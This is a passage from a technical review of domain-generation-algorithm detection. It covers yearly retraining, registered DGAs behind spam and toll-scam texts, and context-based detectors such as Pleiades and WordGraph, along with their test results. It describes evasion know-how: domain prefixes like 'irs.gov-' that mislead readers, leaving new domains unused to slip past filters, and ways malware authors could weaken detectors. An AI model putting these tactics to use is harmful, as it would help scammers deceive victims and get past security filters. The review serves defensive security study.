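A company can also update its detector. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this every year with DRIFT, MIT, NYU and HMT. In periodic retraining, they trained a new detector from scratch on all the data up to a given year and tested it on the next. In continuous learning, they started with the detector trained on 2017–2019 and updated it each year with a single pass through only that year's names. For DRIFT, the yearly update changed only the small final network, not the two transformers.

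Continuous learning and retraining from scratch both reduced the effect of drift, and continuous learning generally did better. DRIFT with continuous learning had the highest F1 score in every test year. It also needs less computing than building DRIFT from scratch, which took about 75 hours on one desktop machine with a powerful graphics card, mostly for pre-training.

A detector can do better by learning from less data at a time, plausibly because old names far outnumber recent ones in the accumulated collection. By 2024 the collection held 48.8 million different benign names, fewer than 4% of which appeared in that year's lists. A pass through the latest year alone gives that year's names much more influence, which would have been especially useful after the sources changed in 2023.

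The result fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' earlier claim that retraining has limited benefit. They based that claim on detectors trained on names from 2023, which deteriorated within a year or two. But both the malware families and the benign sources changed between 2023 and 2024, so those detectors would have done badly however quickly or slowly names normally drift.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that retraining is harder in practice than in their experiment. Somebody has to notice that a detector has deteriorated and obtain correct labels for recent names. The experiment assumes that a full set of labels is ready at the end of each year, but analysts can label a family's names only after they have found the malware and recovered its DGA. The last test year was also unusually easy for retrained detectors, because a detector updated through 2024 could already have learned from every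 family in the test.

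## Scam campaigns that register readable names

Some operators run a DGA privately, register every name it produces, and use the names for spam, scams or advertising. Because the algorithm isn't in a malware sample, analysts can't recover it from one. According to Barnett in *RDGAs The Next Chapter in Domain Generation Algorithms*, the network security company Infoblox coined the term "registered DGA" in 2023 to distinguish this practice from algorithms built into malware.

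### Inferring a private algorithm

A registered DGA produces no failed lookups because every name it generates is registered. Infoblox's *Registered DGAs* explains that researchers can infer the algorithm only by comparing large numbers of registered names.

The pattern in the Hancitor malware's domain names is visible only across many samples. Each sample carried a few ready-made names instead of an algorithm for generating them. Three names from one sample, chopprousite, patiennerrhe and thougolograrly, have no obvious pattern, but names from many samples reuse the same short pieces, as in hadhecrecled, hadrecrolof and hadsparmirat. In 2018, Infoblox built a statistical model of Hancitor's names and combined it with registration patterns to block the malware's servers before new campaigns began.

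Registering names in advance also makes joined words more practical, because a spammer can skip any name that is taken, as Burton, Hoang and colleagues point out in *WordyThief*, a study of one such operator. The disadvantage is the cost. Infoblox estimated that one network had spent more than $1 million on over 500,000 .bond names, or roughly $2 each.

Barnett gives examples of several naming styles:

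| Style | Example (without its ending) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | h87e1mbm0u5f85 | weight-loss pill scam |
| Unrelated words | arriveplanetsnow | VexTrio, which redirects web visitors to scams and malware |
| Words on one theme | castrocountyjail | not stated |
| Variations on one name | area-diplomy24 | sale of fake Russian diplomas |
| Phrase and number | assisted-living-11607 | advertising |

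Infoblox first presented the owner of the .bond network as a malicious actor called Revolver Rabbit, because malware samples contained some of the network's domains. Barnett later corrected this, explaining that the owner is an advertising network that gives up domains it no longer needs, and that nobody could confirm whether criminals had then used them. A shared naming pattern is therefore good evidence of a common owner but not of a crime. Registrars themselves offer customers tools for generating many variations of a name.

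### Recovering WordyThief's word lists

Burton and colleagues use the name WordyThief for a spammer who emailed password-stealing malware from at least December 2019. The spammer had more than 500 domains, many of them made from two words or parts of words, such as blogshed, cloudshed and blogveranda. Because of a mistake, two domains that public reports had listed as command-and-control servers, including babbleabode, also belonged to the network that sent the emails, which let the researchers connect the spam to the malware.

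To recover the word lists, the researchers split each name into its two parts and drew a graph in which each word is a point and a line connects two words that occur together in a name. For example, blogshed connects "blog" to "shed", and cloudshed connects "cloud" to "shed". Words from the same list share far more connections than words from different lists, so the lists separate into visible groups. One algorithm took its first word from a list of colours, such as "tangerine" and "indigo", and its second from a list that mixed whole words such as "sphere" with fragments such as "topia".

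Inferring word lists from observed names gives less certain results than reverse engineering. Geffner could read Suppobox's full word list from the code, whereas Burton and colleagues recovered only partial lists, limited to words the spammer had already used. A name that fits the lists may also belong to somebody else. When the researchers searched network traffic for names that began with a colour, they found "goldmail", which had a very different lookup history from the others and was probably unrelated.

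Burton and colleagues write that spammers often choose natural-looking names "to make addresses look more convincing". That is plausible for an email sender, but it doesn't fully explain WordyThief's names, because the same word lists were used to name command-and-control servers, which only malware contacts. The malware also arrived in attachments, so the recipient had no link to judge.

The spam may have got through mainly because of how the operator set up and timed the domains, not their names. The operator configured each domain properly for sending email, so its messages passed receiving servers' basic checks. The operator also seems to have left many domains unused for a few days to get past filters that treat new domains as suspicious. Of the domains, 259 appeared in two commercial lists of new domains, and other sources had identified only 87 of those as spam or malware.

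### Names that a person has to trust

Few people read the domain names that infected machines look up, but a scam text message works only if the recipient opens the link and believes the page behind it. A readable name can therefore deceive the recipient as well as a classifier.

*Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes scams that begin with a text message that seems to come from a road-toll agency. The message demands payment of a small overdue charge and threatens a late fee. It links to a copy of the agency's payment page, which collects the victim's card number and personal details. One link used thetollroads-paytoll[.]world to imitate the real thetollroads.com. Adding words to a brand's name in this way is called combosquatting. Small phone screens help the scammer by making the whole address harder to inspect.

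Another method exploits the habit of reading from left to right. Unit 42's *The Smishing Deluge* gives the example irs.gov-addpayment[.]info. The registrable name is "gov-addpayment", and its owner put the label "irs" in front, so a reader first sees irs.gov, the address of the US tax authority. Unit 42 found 136,933 registrable names in this campaign, most of them strings joined by hyphens. Among the ten most common opening strings, "com" accounted for 80% of the names and "gov" for about 9%.

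Munny and colleagues studied 67,907 toll-scam domains that the State of Oklahoma had verified. Only 1.3% ended in .com, while five less familiar endings, including .xin and .top, accounted for 87%. By starting a domain with a string such as "com-", scammers can make a link appear to have a familiar ending without registering a name under it.

This is a problem for classifiers that receive only the registrable name, the input Drichel and Meyer recommended. In a link that begins usps.com-posewxts, most of the imitation of the US Postal Service is in the subdomain, which such a classifier doesn't receive. A rule that flags names starting with "com-" would easily catch "com-posewxts", but only while the scammers kept using that prefix. Unit 42 warns that tracking the campaign by patterns in the names alone is "not enough".

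Scammers often leave the brand they are imitating out of the domain name. Infoblox's *Cybercrime Has Become an Industrialized Economy* (2026) reports that 71% of the domains in its customers' phishing incidents did not contain the name of the imitated brand. Infoblox concludes that deception has moved from the domain name to the page itself. However, a single percentage isn't enough to establish a change over time, and a name such as "paytoll" can mislead people without containing a brand.

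VexTrio more likely joins words into domain names such as arriveplanetsnow to evade filters than to persuade people. Its domains mostly redirect visitors to other sites, so few people have reason to read the names. VexTrio may also use word lists because they are a convenient source of unregistered names.

### How common are they?

Between October 2023 and April 2024, Infoblox's detectors found more than 2 million domains from registered DGAs, over 11,000 a day. Software and analysts sorted them into about 52,000 groups, most with no known purpose. VexTrio had registered more than 70,000 names since 2017. Infoblox's *2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report* (2025) also describes two investment-scam operators that use word-based registered DGAs, one of which advertises on Facebook.

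Infoblox's more recent figures cover new domains of every kind. It observed 100.8 million in the year to mid-2025 and classed 25.1% as malicious or suspicious. Confirmed threats made up 1.6% of the total, or one for about every 15 suspicious domains. Infoblox's *2026 Threat Landscape Report* (2026) puts the next year's total at 120 million, with 27 million malicious or suspicious. Infoblox's *The Cybercrime Machine* (2026) reports that scam-related domains increased by 62%.

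Infoblox sells protection against these domains, and its "suspicious" category is broad. For comparison, Rose and Aaron (2026), writing for a consulting firm, found in *Submission of Interisle research report* that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of all domains registered in 2025 under generic endings. Generic endings include .com and .top but not national endings such as .de.

None of these figures counts readable names. Studies of bulk registration might seem to help, but their results depend heavily on how they define a batch:

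| Study | What counts as a batch | Malicious domains in batches |
|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) | at least five with the same registrar and registration date | 77.9% |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) | same registrar, same time and similar spelling | 7.9% |

The first definition is loose, because five unrelated criminals could easily use the same large registrar on the same day. The second is likely to miss names made of joined words. It measures similarity by how many characters must change to turn one name into another, and blogveranda and cloudshed differ greatly by that measure, though they came from the same spammer. Names in the first study's batches often follow short patterns of letters and digits, such as 10jfr and 10jgr, so names registered in bulk are not necessarily readable.

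### Gravity Falls: four years of scam texts

Wong and Hastings collected domains from scam text messages sent between 2022 and 2025. They also searched DNS records for other domains at the same internet addresses. They call the collection Gravity Falls and divide it into four clusters, each of which emerged in roughly one calendar year:

| Cluster | Names | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cats Cradle (2022) | five to eight random letters | finding people who respond |
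| Double Helix (2023) | joined dictionary words | finding people who respond |
| Pandora's Box (2024) | delivery words and brands, with short random endings | stealing passwords and identities |
| Easy Rider (2025) | road-toll and government words, with random endings | collecting fake fees and fines |

The "random endings" are extra characters at the end of the registrable name, not public suffixes such as .com. In the first two clusters, the links led to pages that imitated a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from programs. Wong and Hastings think the scammers used these pages to check which targets were real.

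They tested four detectors on 3,000 names from each cluster. Two of the detectors, an entropy test and Exp0se, use fixed rules. The other two are neural networks that their developers had already trained, an LSTM and a convolutional network called DGAD. These are the shares of names they caught:

| Detector | Random letters | Joined words | Delivery themes | Toll themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.0% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
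| Exp0se | 91.7% | 1.5% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| LSTM | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DGAD | 91.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

DGAD caught the most joined-word names, 133 out of 3,000. Exp0se did much better on the themed names than on the joined words, probably because the themed names have random endings that resemble the strings it was designed to catch. DGAD missed almost all the themed names despite those endings, so its success on wholly random names did not carry over to partly random ones.

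The results table gives no false positive rates, so a detection rate of 40% or 47% is hard to judge. An earlier version of the experiment mixed scam names with roughly equal numbers from Alexa's list and reported precision, the share of flagged names that were malicious. The precision figures imply that Exp0se flagged about 10% of the Alexa names and DGAD about 4%.

If the same rates applied in the later test, DGAD flagged joined words about as often as it flagged popular websites, which is no better than guessing. Exp0se flagged joined words less often than popular websites. Its results on the themed names are somewhat informative, but one false alarm for every ten benign names would make it useless as an automatic filter.

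The LSTM result is weak evidence about LSTMs in general. The tool caught about five of the 3,000 random names, although such networks usually recognise random letters best. Wong and Hastings found no sign of a fault because repeated runs gave consistent results, but a wrongly configured tool would also be consistent. They also counted any name that a tool could not process as a miss.

Several of the tools are old. The public code for Exp0se dates from 2015 and that for the LSTM from 2019. Wong and Hastings chose freely available tools rather than the most advanced ones, and used each as supplied, without retraining it on scam names. The test is therefore good evidence that these detectors fail on joined words they were not trained for, but not that a newer or retrained detector would fail too.

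### Why did the names change?

Wong and Hastings think one actor was probably behind all four clusters. The messages had similar senders and writing styles, the domains used some of the same hosting companies, and the texts usually arrived within a day of registration. The researchers tentatively link the activity to the Smishing Triad, a China-based group known for scam texts.

These similarities could instead come from separate groups that bought from the same sellers. Infoblox reports that several groups have sent postal scams using the same ready-made kit, and Unit 42 describes a market in which different sellers supply phone numbers, domains, web pages and message delivery. If separate groups were responsible, the four clusters would show how the market changed rather than how one actor learned.

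New lures could explain the delivery and toll names even if there was only one actor. A message about a missing parcel needs a link that looks related to parcels. Postal scams were also spreading well beyond this collection. Infoblox dates a surge to August 2023, and *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found a sharp rise in domains imitating the US Postal Service between 2022 and 2024. Random endings let a scammer register thousands of variations on one theme, whether or not the endings also confuse a detector.

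The change from random letters to joined words is harder to explain this way, because the apparent purpose stayed the same and the links still led to fake CAPTCHA pages. Detection may have prompted the change, but recipients may also have been less willing to open links that looked like gibberish. Wong and Hastings have no record of which names phone companies or security products blocked in 2022.

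## Detection from context: failed lookups, repeated words and registration records

The name heavenshake.net alone gives a classifier little information. But an infected machine that looks it up usually looks up many similar names too, other infected machines look up the same names, and almost none of them are registered. Context-aware detectors use these patterns. Some require records of which machine made each lookup, some require only the names looked up across a whole network, and others require registration dates.

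### Machines that fail on the same names

*From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes Pleiades, a detector that finds DGAs without a malware sample. Infected machines with the same DGA and seed look up overlapping sets of non-existent names, but people who mistype an address rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

Pleiades collects a network's failed lookups for a day and groups the names in two ways. The first method splits the names into batches of ten, measures features of their text such as length, ending, entropy and n-gram frequencies, and groups batches with similar measurements. The second groups names looked up by mostly the same machines. A machine that failed on hundreds of names counts for less per name than one that failed on a few. Pleiades then keeps only sets of at least 40 names that both methods grouped together, which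 removes many groups that arose by chance.

A classifier compares each remaining set with known DGAs and with popular websites, and Pleiades drops sets that look benign or mixed. If a set doesn't closely match any known DGA, Pleiades treats it as the output of a new DGA and trains a model on it. It can then identify other infected machines from ten failed lookups each.

On four known malware families, the classifier caught 99.7% of batches of ten at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With batches of five, it caught between 95% and 99%, depending on the family, and false positives became more common. But the benign batches came from Alexa's 10,000 most popular websites, so this test doesn't show how the classifier treats typing errors and misconfigured devices.

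A trial on live traffic is better evidence. From November 2010 to January 2012, the researchers ran Pleiades at a large North American internet provider, where about 187,600 machines a day had at least one failed lookup. It found twelve DGAs, six from known malware families and six that matched no malware the researchers knew of. On the day it discovered each DGA, Pleiades found an average of 32 infected machines, and in one case only five.

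In fifteen months, Pleiades raised only five kinds of false alarm. One came from Chrome's random test lookups, and another from a wireless hotspot product that makes similar tests. Two came from slight variations on ordinary words such as "gazzetta" and "computer". The fifth probably came from internal names that had leaked from a US government network. All except the Chrome lookups soon disappeared, so waiting a few days before raising an alarm would have avoided most of them. Nobody had a complete list of infections, so the number of DGAs that Pleiades missed in the trial is unknown.

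Pleiades could find pronounceable names, since one of the new DGAs it detected produced names such as lymylorozig.eu and gacezobeqon.eu. Whether it would find names made of joined words is less clear, because none of the published examples comes from a family that picks words from a list. Grouping names by the machines that looked them up would still connect such names, but the classifier might drop the group because its names resemble those of popular websites.

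After finding an infected machine, Pleiades tries to identify the operator's server from the machine's successful lookups. It has to classify these names one at a time, without the advantage of batches. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught over 90% of the names from three families and 78% from a fourth, but only 21% from Shiz and 16% from Boonana. Boonana's names are hard to model because they put random labels in front of names that belong to many different hosting services. Pleiades was therefore much better at finding infected machines than at identifying the servers they contacted.

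### Recovering a word list from traffic

*Dictionary Extraction and Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names in Passive DNS* (Pereira, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) introduced WordGraph, a method for detecting generated domain names made of joined words. It needs many looked-up names but no record of who looked them up.

WordGraph has no dictionary, so it extracts words from the domain names themselves. If two or more names share a string of at least three characters, it treats that string as a word. From facetype, facetime, bedtime, faceboard, bedboard and bedding, it extracts "face", "time", "bed" and "board", along with the accidental "facet". It then builds a separate graph for each public suffix, linking words that occur in the same name. Burton and colleagues linked words the same way for WordyThief. They started with domains they had already tied to the spammer, whereas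 WordGraph starts with a mixture of benign and malicious names.

Benign names repeat words too, but the links between those words form a different pattern. A DGA repeatedly combines the words on its list, so each word gets many links and the list becomes a dense, fairly even cluster. Words in benign names have fewer and less regular links. WordGraph drops words with fewer than three links and divides the rest into connected pieces. It measures five properties of each piece, such as the average number of links per word and the average number of steps between two words. A decision tree, trained on pieces the researchers had labelled, then classifies each piece as a malware word list or not. The measurements don't depend on the particular words, so the tree can recognise a completely new list.

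WordGraph flags a name if it contains two words from the same recovered list and has the same ending as the names from which WordGraph recovered that list.

Pereira and colleagues tested this on Alexa names and on Suppobox names from three word lists. They compared WordGraph with a convolutional network and a random forest that judge single names, and set every detector's threshold so that it caught all the generated names. These are the resulting FPRs:

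| Word list in the test | WordGraph | Convolutional network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists also used in training | 0.003–0.027% | 1.4–1.8% | 100% |
| List 1, absent from training | 0.007% | 8.4% | 100% |
| List 2, absent from training | 0.013% | 5.0% | 72% |
| List 3, absent from training | 0% | 59% | 100% |

Like other name-only classifiers, the network did well on familiar lists and much worse on new ones. But catching every malicious name is hard for a detector that scores names individually, because one unusually benign-looking name can force it to use a lower threshold for all the others. The network would probably have done much better at a TPR of 95%. WordGraph also had the advantage of examining the whole test set together.

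In a harder test, the researchers hid one day's 169 Suppobox names among 10,000 benign ones to imitate a network with one infected machine. WordGraph still found all 169, with no false alarms. The 338 words in those names were evidently enough to reveal Suppobox's 384-word list.

The researchers then trained WordGraph on failed lookups from three days of December 2016 traffic from internet providers, schools and businesses, and ran it on another five days of that traffic. It found 81 word lists. DGArchive contained 15 of them, and WordGraph had recovered each of those completely. The researchers checked the other 66 by hand and judged them all malicious, but this evidence is weaker because they had no malware code to confirm it. Those 66 lists produced names such as apartonly.gq and quitethough.cf.

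The daily analysis took about half an hour on an ordinary computer. The researchers had removed names with fewer than five lookups a day to keep the data manageable. On a real network, this step could remove every name looked up by a single infected machine if it tried each name only once.

### How soon a word repeats

The method in *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* is simpler and needs no training. A monitor splits the domain names in each machine's failed lookups into words, counts how often each word occurs, and raises an alarm when any count reaches a threshold.

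How quickly this works follows from the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. Suppose a DGA draws words from a list of $n$, each equally likely. The second word differs from the first with probability $1-1/n$, the third differs from both with probability $1-2/n$, and so on. After $k$ draws, the probability that at least one word has occurred twice is

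$$P(\text{repeat})=1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

With 1,300 words, roughly the size that Threatpost reported for Matsnu's list, the probability of a repeated word is 48.8% after 42 draws and 50.5% after 43. A repeat is therefore more likely than not after 11 names of four words each, or 22 names of two words. The paper puts the even chance at about $\sqrt{n}$ draws, which would be 36, but the probability after 36 draws is only 39%. A closer estimate is $1.18\sqrt{n}$. Results for real lists will differ somewhat. Matsnu, for example, draws nouns and verbs separately, and any DGA that favours some words will repeat a word sooner.

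Ordinary users repeat words as well. The paper's recorded traffic includes a failed lookup for wheagoogle.com, and someone who mistypes another Google address will repeat "google". A device that keeps looking for retired servers may repeat its company's name. The monitor therefore ignores very short words, discards old counts, and can wait for a third occurrence instead of a second.

Suppose one in 50 of a person's failed lookups contains "google", and the lookups are independent. Among 20 failed lookups, the chance of at least two such names is 6%, and the chance of at least three is 0.7%. Raising the threshold from two to three would therefore remove nearly nine in ten of these false alarms.

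It also delays detection. With 1,300 equally likely words, the chance that some word has appeared three times passes 50% only after about 200 draws. Pereira and colleagues report that Matsnu generates four names a day. At four words per name, a second occurrence would take about three days and a third more than twelve. A monitor that erased its counts every day would probably detect neither.

The paper reports that nearly every family it tested could be detected within 3 to 27 failed lookups with a threshold of three. This is surprisingly quick, because if Suppobox's 384 words were equally likely, it would typically take about 45 names for some word to appear a third time. Perhaps Suppobox uses some words more than others, or the program that splits names finds the same fragments inside different words.

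Nymaim2 was the exception. It draws its first word from a list of 2,450 and its second from a list of 4,387, so the same word seldom comes up three times. To catch it, the researchers added a rule that compares a machine's last five failed lookups and reacts if they have a similar structure, for example if all are long or all have the same number of words. These are the average numbers of lookups before the rule reacted:

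| Source of the names | Lookups needed |
|---|---|
| Word-based malware, including Nymaim2 | about 5 |
| Failed lookups at the University of Piraeus | 6.9 |
| DeceptionDGA, two versions | 7.0 and 7.8 |
| Khaos | 9.5 |
| Alexa's list | 24.2 |

The rule can't react before the fifth lookup, and on the university's traffic it needed only about two more. It reacted to that traffic sooner than to DeceptionDGA or Khaos. The researchers point out that DGAs had produced at least 7% of the university's names. But that can't explain much of the result, because five generated names in a row would be very rare in a list that is 93% other names. The rule looks accurate only when popular websites are used as the comparison.

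The university's list also combined failed lookups from the entire network without showing which machine made each one, so we can't use it to work out how often one clean machine would set off the word counter or the structure rule. Someone would have to measure that rate before a company could rely on either method.

### Registration records

WHOIS is a system of public records about who registered a domain name and when. Curtin and colleagues gave a detector facts from these records, such as the number of days since registration and whether the record includes a contact address. If a name had no record, all these values were zero.

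Their detector uses pairs of LSTMs that predict each character of a name from the ones before it. One LSTM in each pair was trained on benign names and the other on generated names, so comparing their predictions shows which kind a new name resembles more. The full model does this separately for the registrable name and any subdomain, then combines the results with the public suffix and the WHOIS data.

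The researchers left one malware family at a time out of training. They measured the area under the curve only up to an FPR of 1%, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1:

| Family left out | LSTM, name only | Same LSTM with WHOIS | Full model with WHOIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsnu | 0.501 | 0.546 | 0.891 |
| Rovnix | 0.515 | 0.635 | 0.805 |
| Gozi | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.773 |
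| Suppobox | 0.579 | 0.798 | 0.568 |
| Conficker | 0.836 | 0.619 | 0.649 |
| Necurs | 0.813 | 0.514 | 0.581 |

The full model caught 95% of Matsnu's names at an FPR of 0.5%. WHOIS data may not explain all of this result, because the full model also splits names into parts. The effect of WHOIS data is clearer in a simple model based on pairs of letters, whose score on Matsnu rose from 0.581 to 0.824 when the researchers added only that data.

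On Suppobox, WHOIS data improved only the simpler LSTM, and the full model did slightly worse than the LSTM that used names alone. The dataset had just 258 Suppobox names, so this difference may not mean much. For Conficker and Necurs, whose names look random, adding WHOIS data made the results clearly worse.

A more basic problem with the test is that WHOIS records existed for 91.7% of the benign names but only 0.18% of the generated ones, so the detector could do well largely by learning whether a name was registered. Curtin and colleagues calculated that flagging every name without a record would catch 96.5% of generated names and wrongly flag 8.3% of benign ones. On real failed lookups, this clue would mostly disappear, because a mistyped address usually has no record either. On successful lookups, the only generated names left are the few that somebody registered. Only about 2,300 of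 the 1.28 million generated names in the data had records, so the results provide little evidence about whether WHOIS would expose the name an operator actually uses.

Registration records might still help detect names that look benign. Curtin and colleagues argue that an attacker can change the letters of a name freely but can't easily give it an old registration date. That would require registering the name months in advance and perhaps running a harmless website on it. Their argument seems right for DGAs that produce new names every day. It applies less to operators who can prepare names early, and WordyThief's operator seems to have left domains unused for a few days so that they would look less new.

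Registration records can also be hard to access. Curtin and colleagues collected theirs while WHOIS was still largely public, before the effects of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, were clear. They expected the loss of contact details to matter little because the dates were more useful, and suggested services that track DNS activity as a replacement. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, report that more and more WHOIS records are anonymised. This makes it harder to clear a wrongly flagged domain by showing that it belongs to a legitimate company.

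### When the name is enough

Name-only classifiers do as well as context-aware ones on some data. In Curtin and colleagues' test, the LSTM without WHOIS was better at detecting several random-looking families. In Pereira and colleagues' test, the convolutional network came fairly close to WordGraph when it had trained on the same word lists. B-ResNet's published error rates on single names from the Aachen traffic are similar to those of Pleiades on batches of ten. However, the two tests used different data, and B-ResNet benefited from clues around the registrable name.

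Detectors can also discover a new DGA without context. *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information* (2022) evaluated 59,690 classifiers on 94 families and withheld families from training to simulate new ones. The best approach combined regular expressions, which are text patterns, with a neural network that assigns domain names to known families. According to the paper, this combination detected several unknown DGAs with high probability and was as accurate as the best earlier methods on known ones.

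Name-only classifiers are therefore competitive on random-looking names and familiar word lists. WordGraph's advantage over the convolutional network was greatest on new word lists, where the network's false positive rate ranged from 5% to 59% depending on the list.

The value of these comparisons depends on the conditions behind them. The nine assumptions that Cebere and colleagues checked cover the foundations of detection, the design of experiments and the deployment of detectors. For each assumption, they explained the underlying security concept and recommended better practice. They assessed how well the field's claims rest on realistic conditions, not which detector has the lowest error rate.

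The detectors in this section depend on assumptions at all three levels. Pleiades relies on infected machines producing many failed lookups, which is an assumption about how malware works. Curtin and colleagues' experiment relies on popular websites being representative of the benign names a detector will meet. The word counter, once deployed, relies on being able to tell one machine's lookups from another's.

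### Costs and blind spots

Pleiades and WordGraph both collect a day's lookups before analysing them, so an infected machine may reach its server and receive instructions before they detect it. A name-only classifier can classify a name before the connection begins. The random forest in *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, for example, takes less than two milliseconds per name. A network could use such a classifier to block the most obvious names immediately and leave the rest for slower analysis. In Bilbo's trial, which used a simple version of this approach, several high scores led investigators to one machine.

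Context can also reveal what people do online. Pleiades needs traffic recorded between individual machines and their DNS server, because beyond the server all lookups appear to come from the same place. Even in this traffic, several computers behind one home router look like a single machine. Recordings that don't identify the machines, like those from Aachen, can't be used for this kind of analysis. WordGraph is a useful compromise because it can work with names alone if the collection is large enough.

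Encryption may hide lookups from a network monitor, but the DNS server that answers them can still read them, so a company that runs its own server loses less visibility. The paper on repeated words also cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that failed lookups leave recognisable patterns even in encrypted traffic.

Some malware produces too few failed lookups to analyse, and dormant malware produces none. Zeus.v3, one of the families that Pleiades found, normally gets its instructions from other infected machines and uses its DGA only when that fails. Matsnu first tries a built-in list of names. A hundred machines infected with Matsnu and using the same seed would all look up the same four generated names a day, far fewer than the 40 that Pleiades requires. WordGraph recovered only 82 words from a month's output of 590 Matsnu names, enough to detect 273 of the names.

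Registered DGAs avoid failed lookups altogether. An analyst can still look for repeated words among successful lookups, as Burton and colleagues did, but must then separate the malicious names from a much larger number of benign ones. Abbink and Doerr proposed a method that could help by looking for names whose popularity on a large network suddenly rises and falls. It ignores the text of the names, so those made of joined words are no harder to detect than those made of random letters.

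Malware authors can also respond to these methods. A much larger word list would delay repeats, but the more common words it contains, the more of its names are already registered. Extra lookups unrelated to the real server could interfere with a model of the DGA, but they make an infected machine easier to detect by counting failed lookups. Antonakakis and colleagues expected that random extra names would rarely form a group of their own, but that a second set of names from the same DGA could make its model less accurate.

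### Detectors in use

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of detectors in regular use. They studied a security vendor whose customers include more than 65,000 organisations. The vendor's detectors use domain names, registration records and patterns of lookups, but Liu and colleagues treat the detectors as a group and don't show how much context the DGA detectors use.

Between 2019 and 2024, customers reported 1,130 false alarms from the DGA detectors, and the vendor's analysts accepted 1,114 of them. The same table lists about 11 million DGA detections a day, which would make the error rate almost zero, but that figure doesn't fit the paper's total of 1.6 million new malicious domains a day from all detectors together. Customers also report only the errors they notice, and few will notice that a firewall has blocked a name that doesn't exist. The reports are evidence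 that the DGA detectors rarely disrupted customers' work, but they don't measure the detectors' false positive rate.

Across all its detectors, the vendor learned of half of the false alarms only after more than 120 days, so Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating a detector in real use for more than four months. They found that four lists of popular websites together contained only about 38% of the registrable names behind the false alarms. A detector can therefore perform well on such lists without being tested on most of the benign names that cause complaints.

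The researchers built IOBHunter, a tool that uses a language model to search the web for trustworthy evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate, such as a government page that mentions its owner. Between March and May 2025, the vendor flagged 15 million domains of all kinds, and the tool found such evidence for 6,571 of them. Analysts confirmed that 4,338 of these were false alarms and that 2,051 were legitimate sites that attackers had compromised. The tool could help when a small business's name resembles the joined words that a DGA produces, but not when lookups fail, because an unregistered name is unlikely to have a trustworthy page about it.

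*Deep Learning Malicious Domain Detection*, an undated DNS-OARC presentation, describes São Paulo State University's work to connect neural-network DGA detectors to its own DNS records. The university had collected more than 3.5 billion entries from two sites. The detectors were ready, but the university had not finished connecting them to the records, so the presentation has no results from live traffic.
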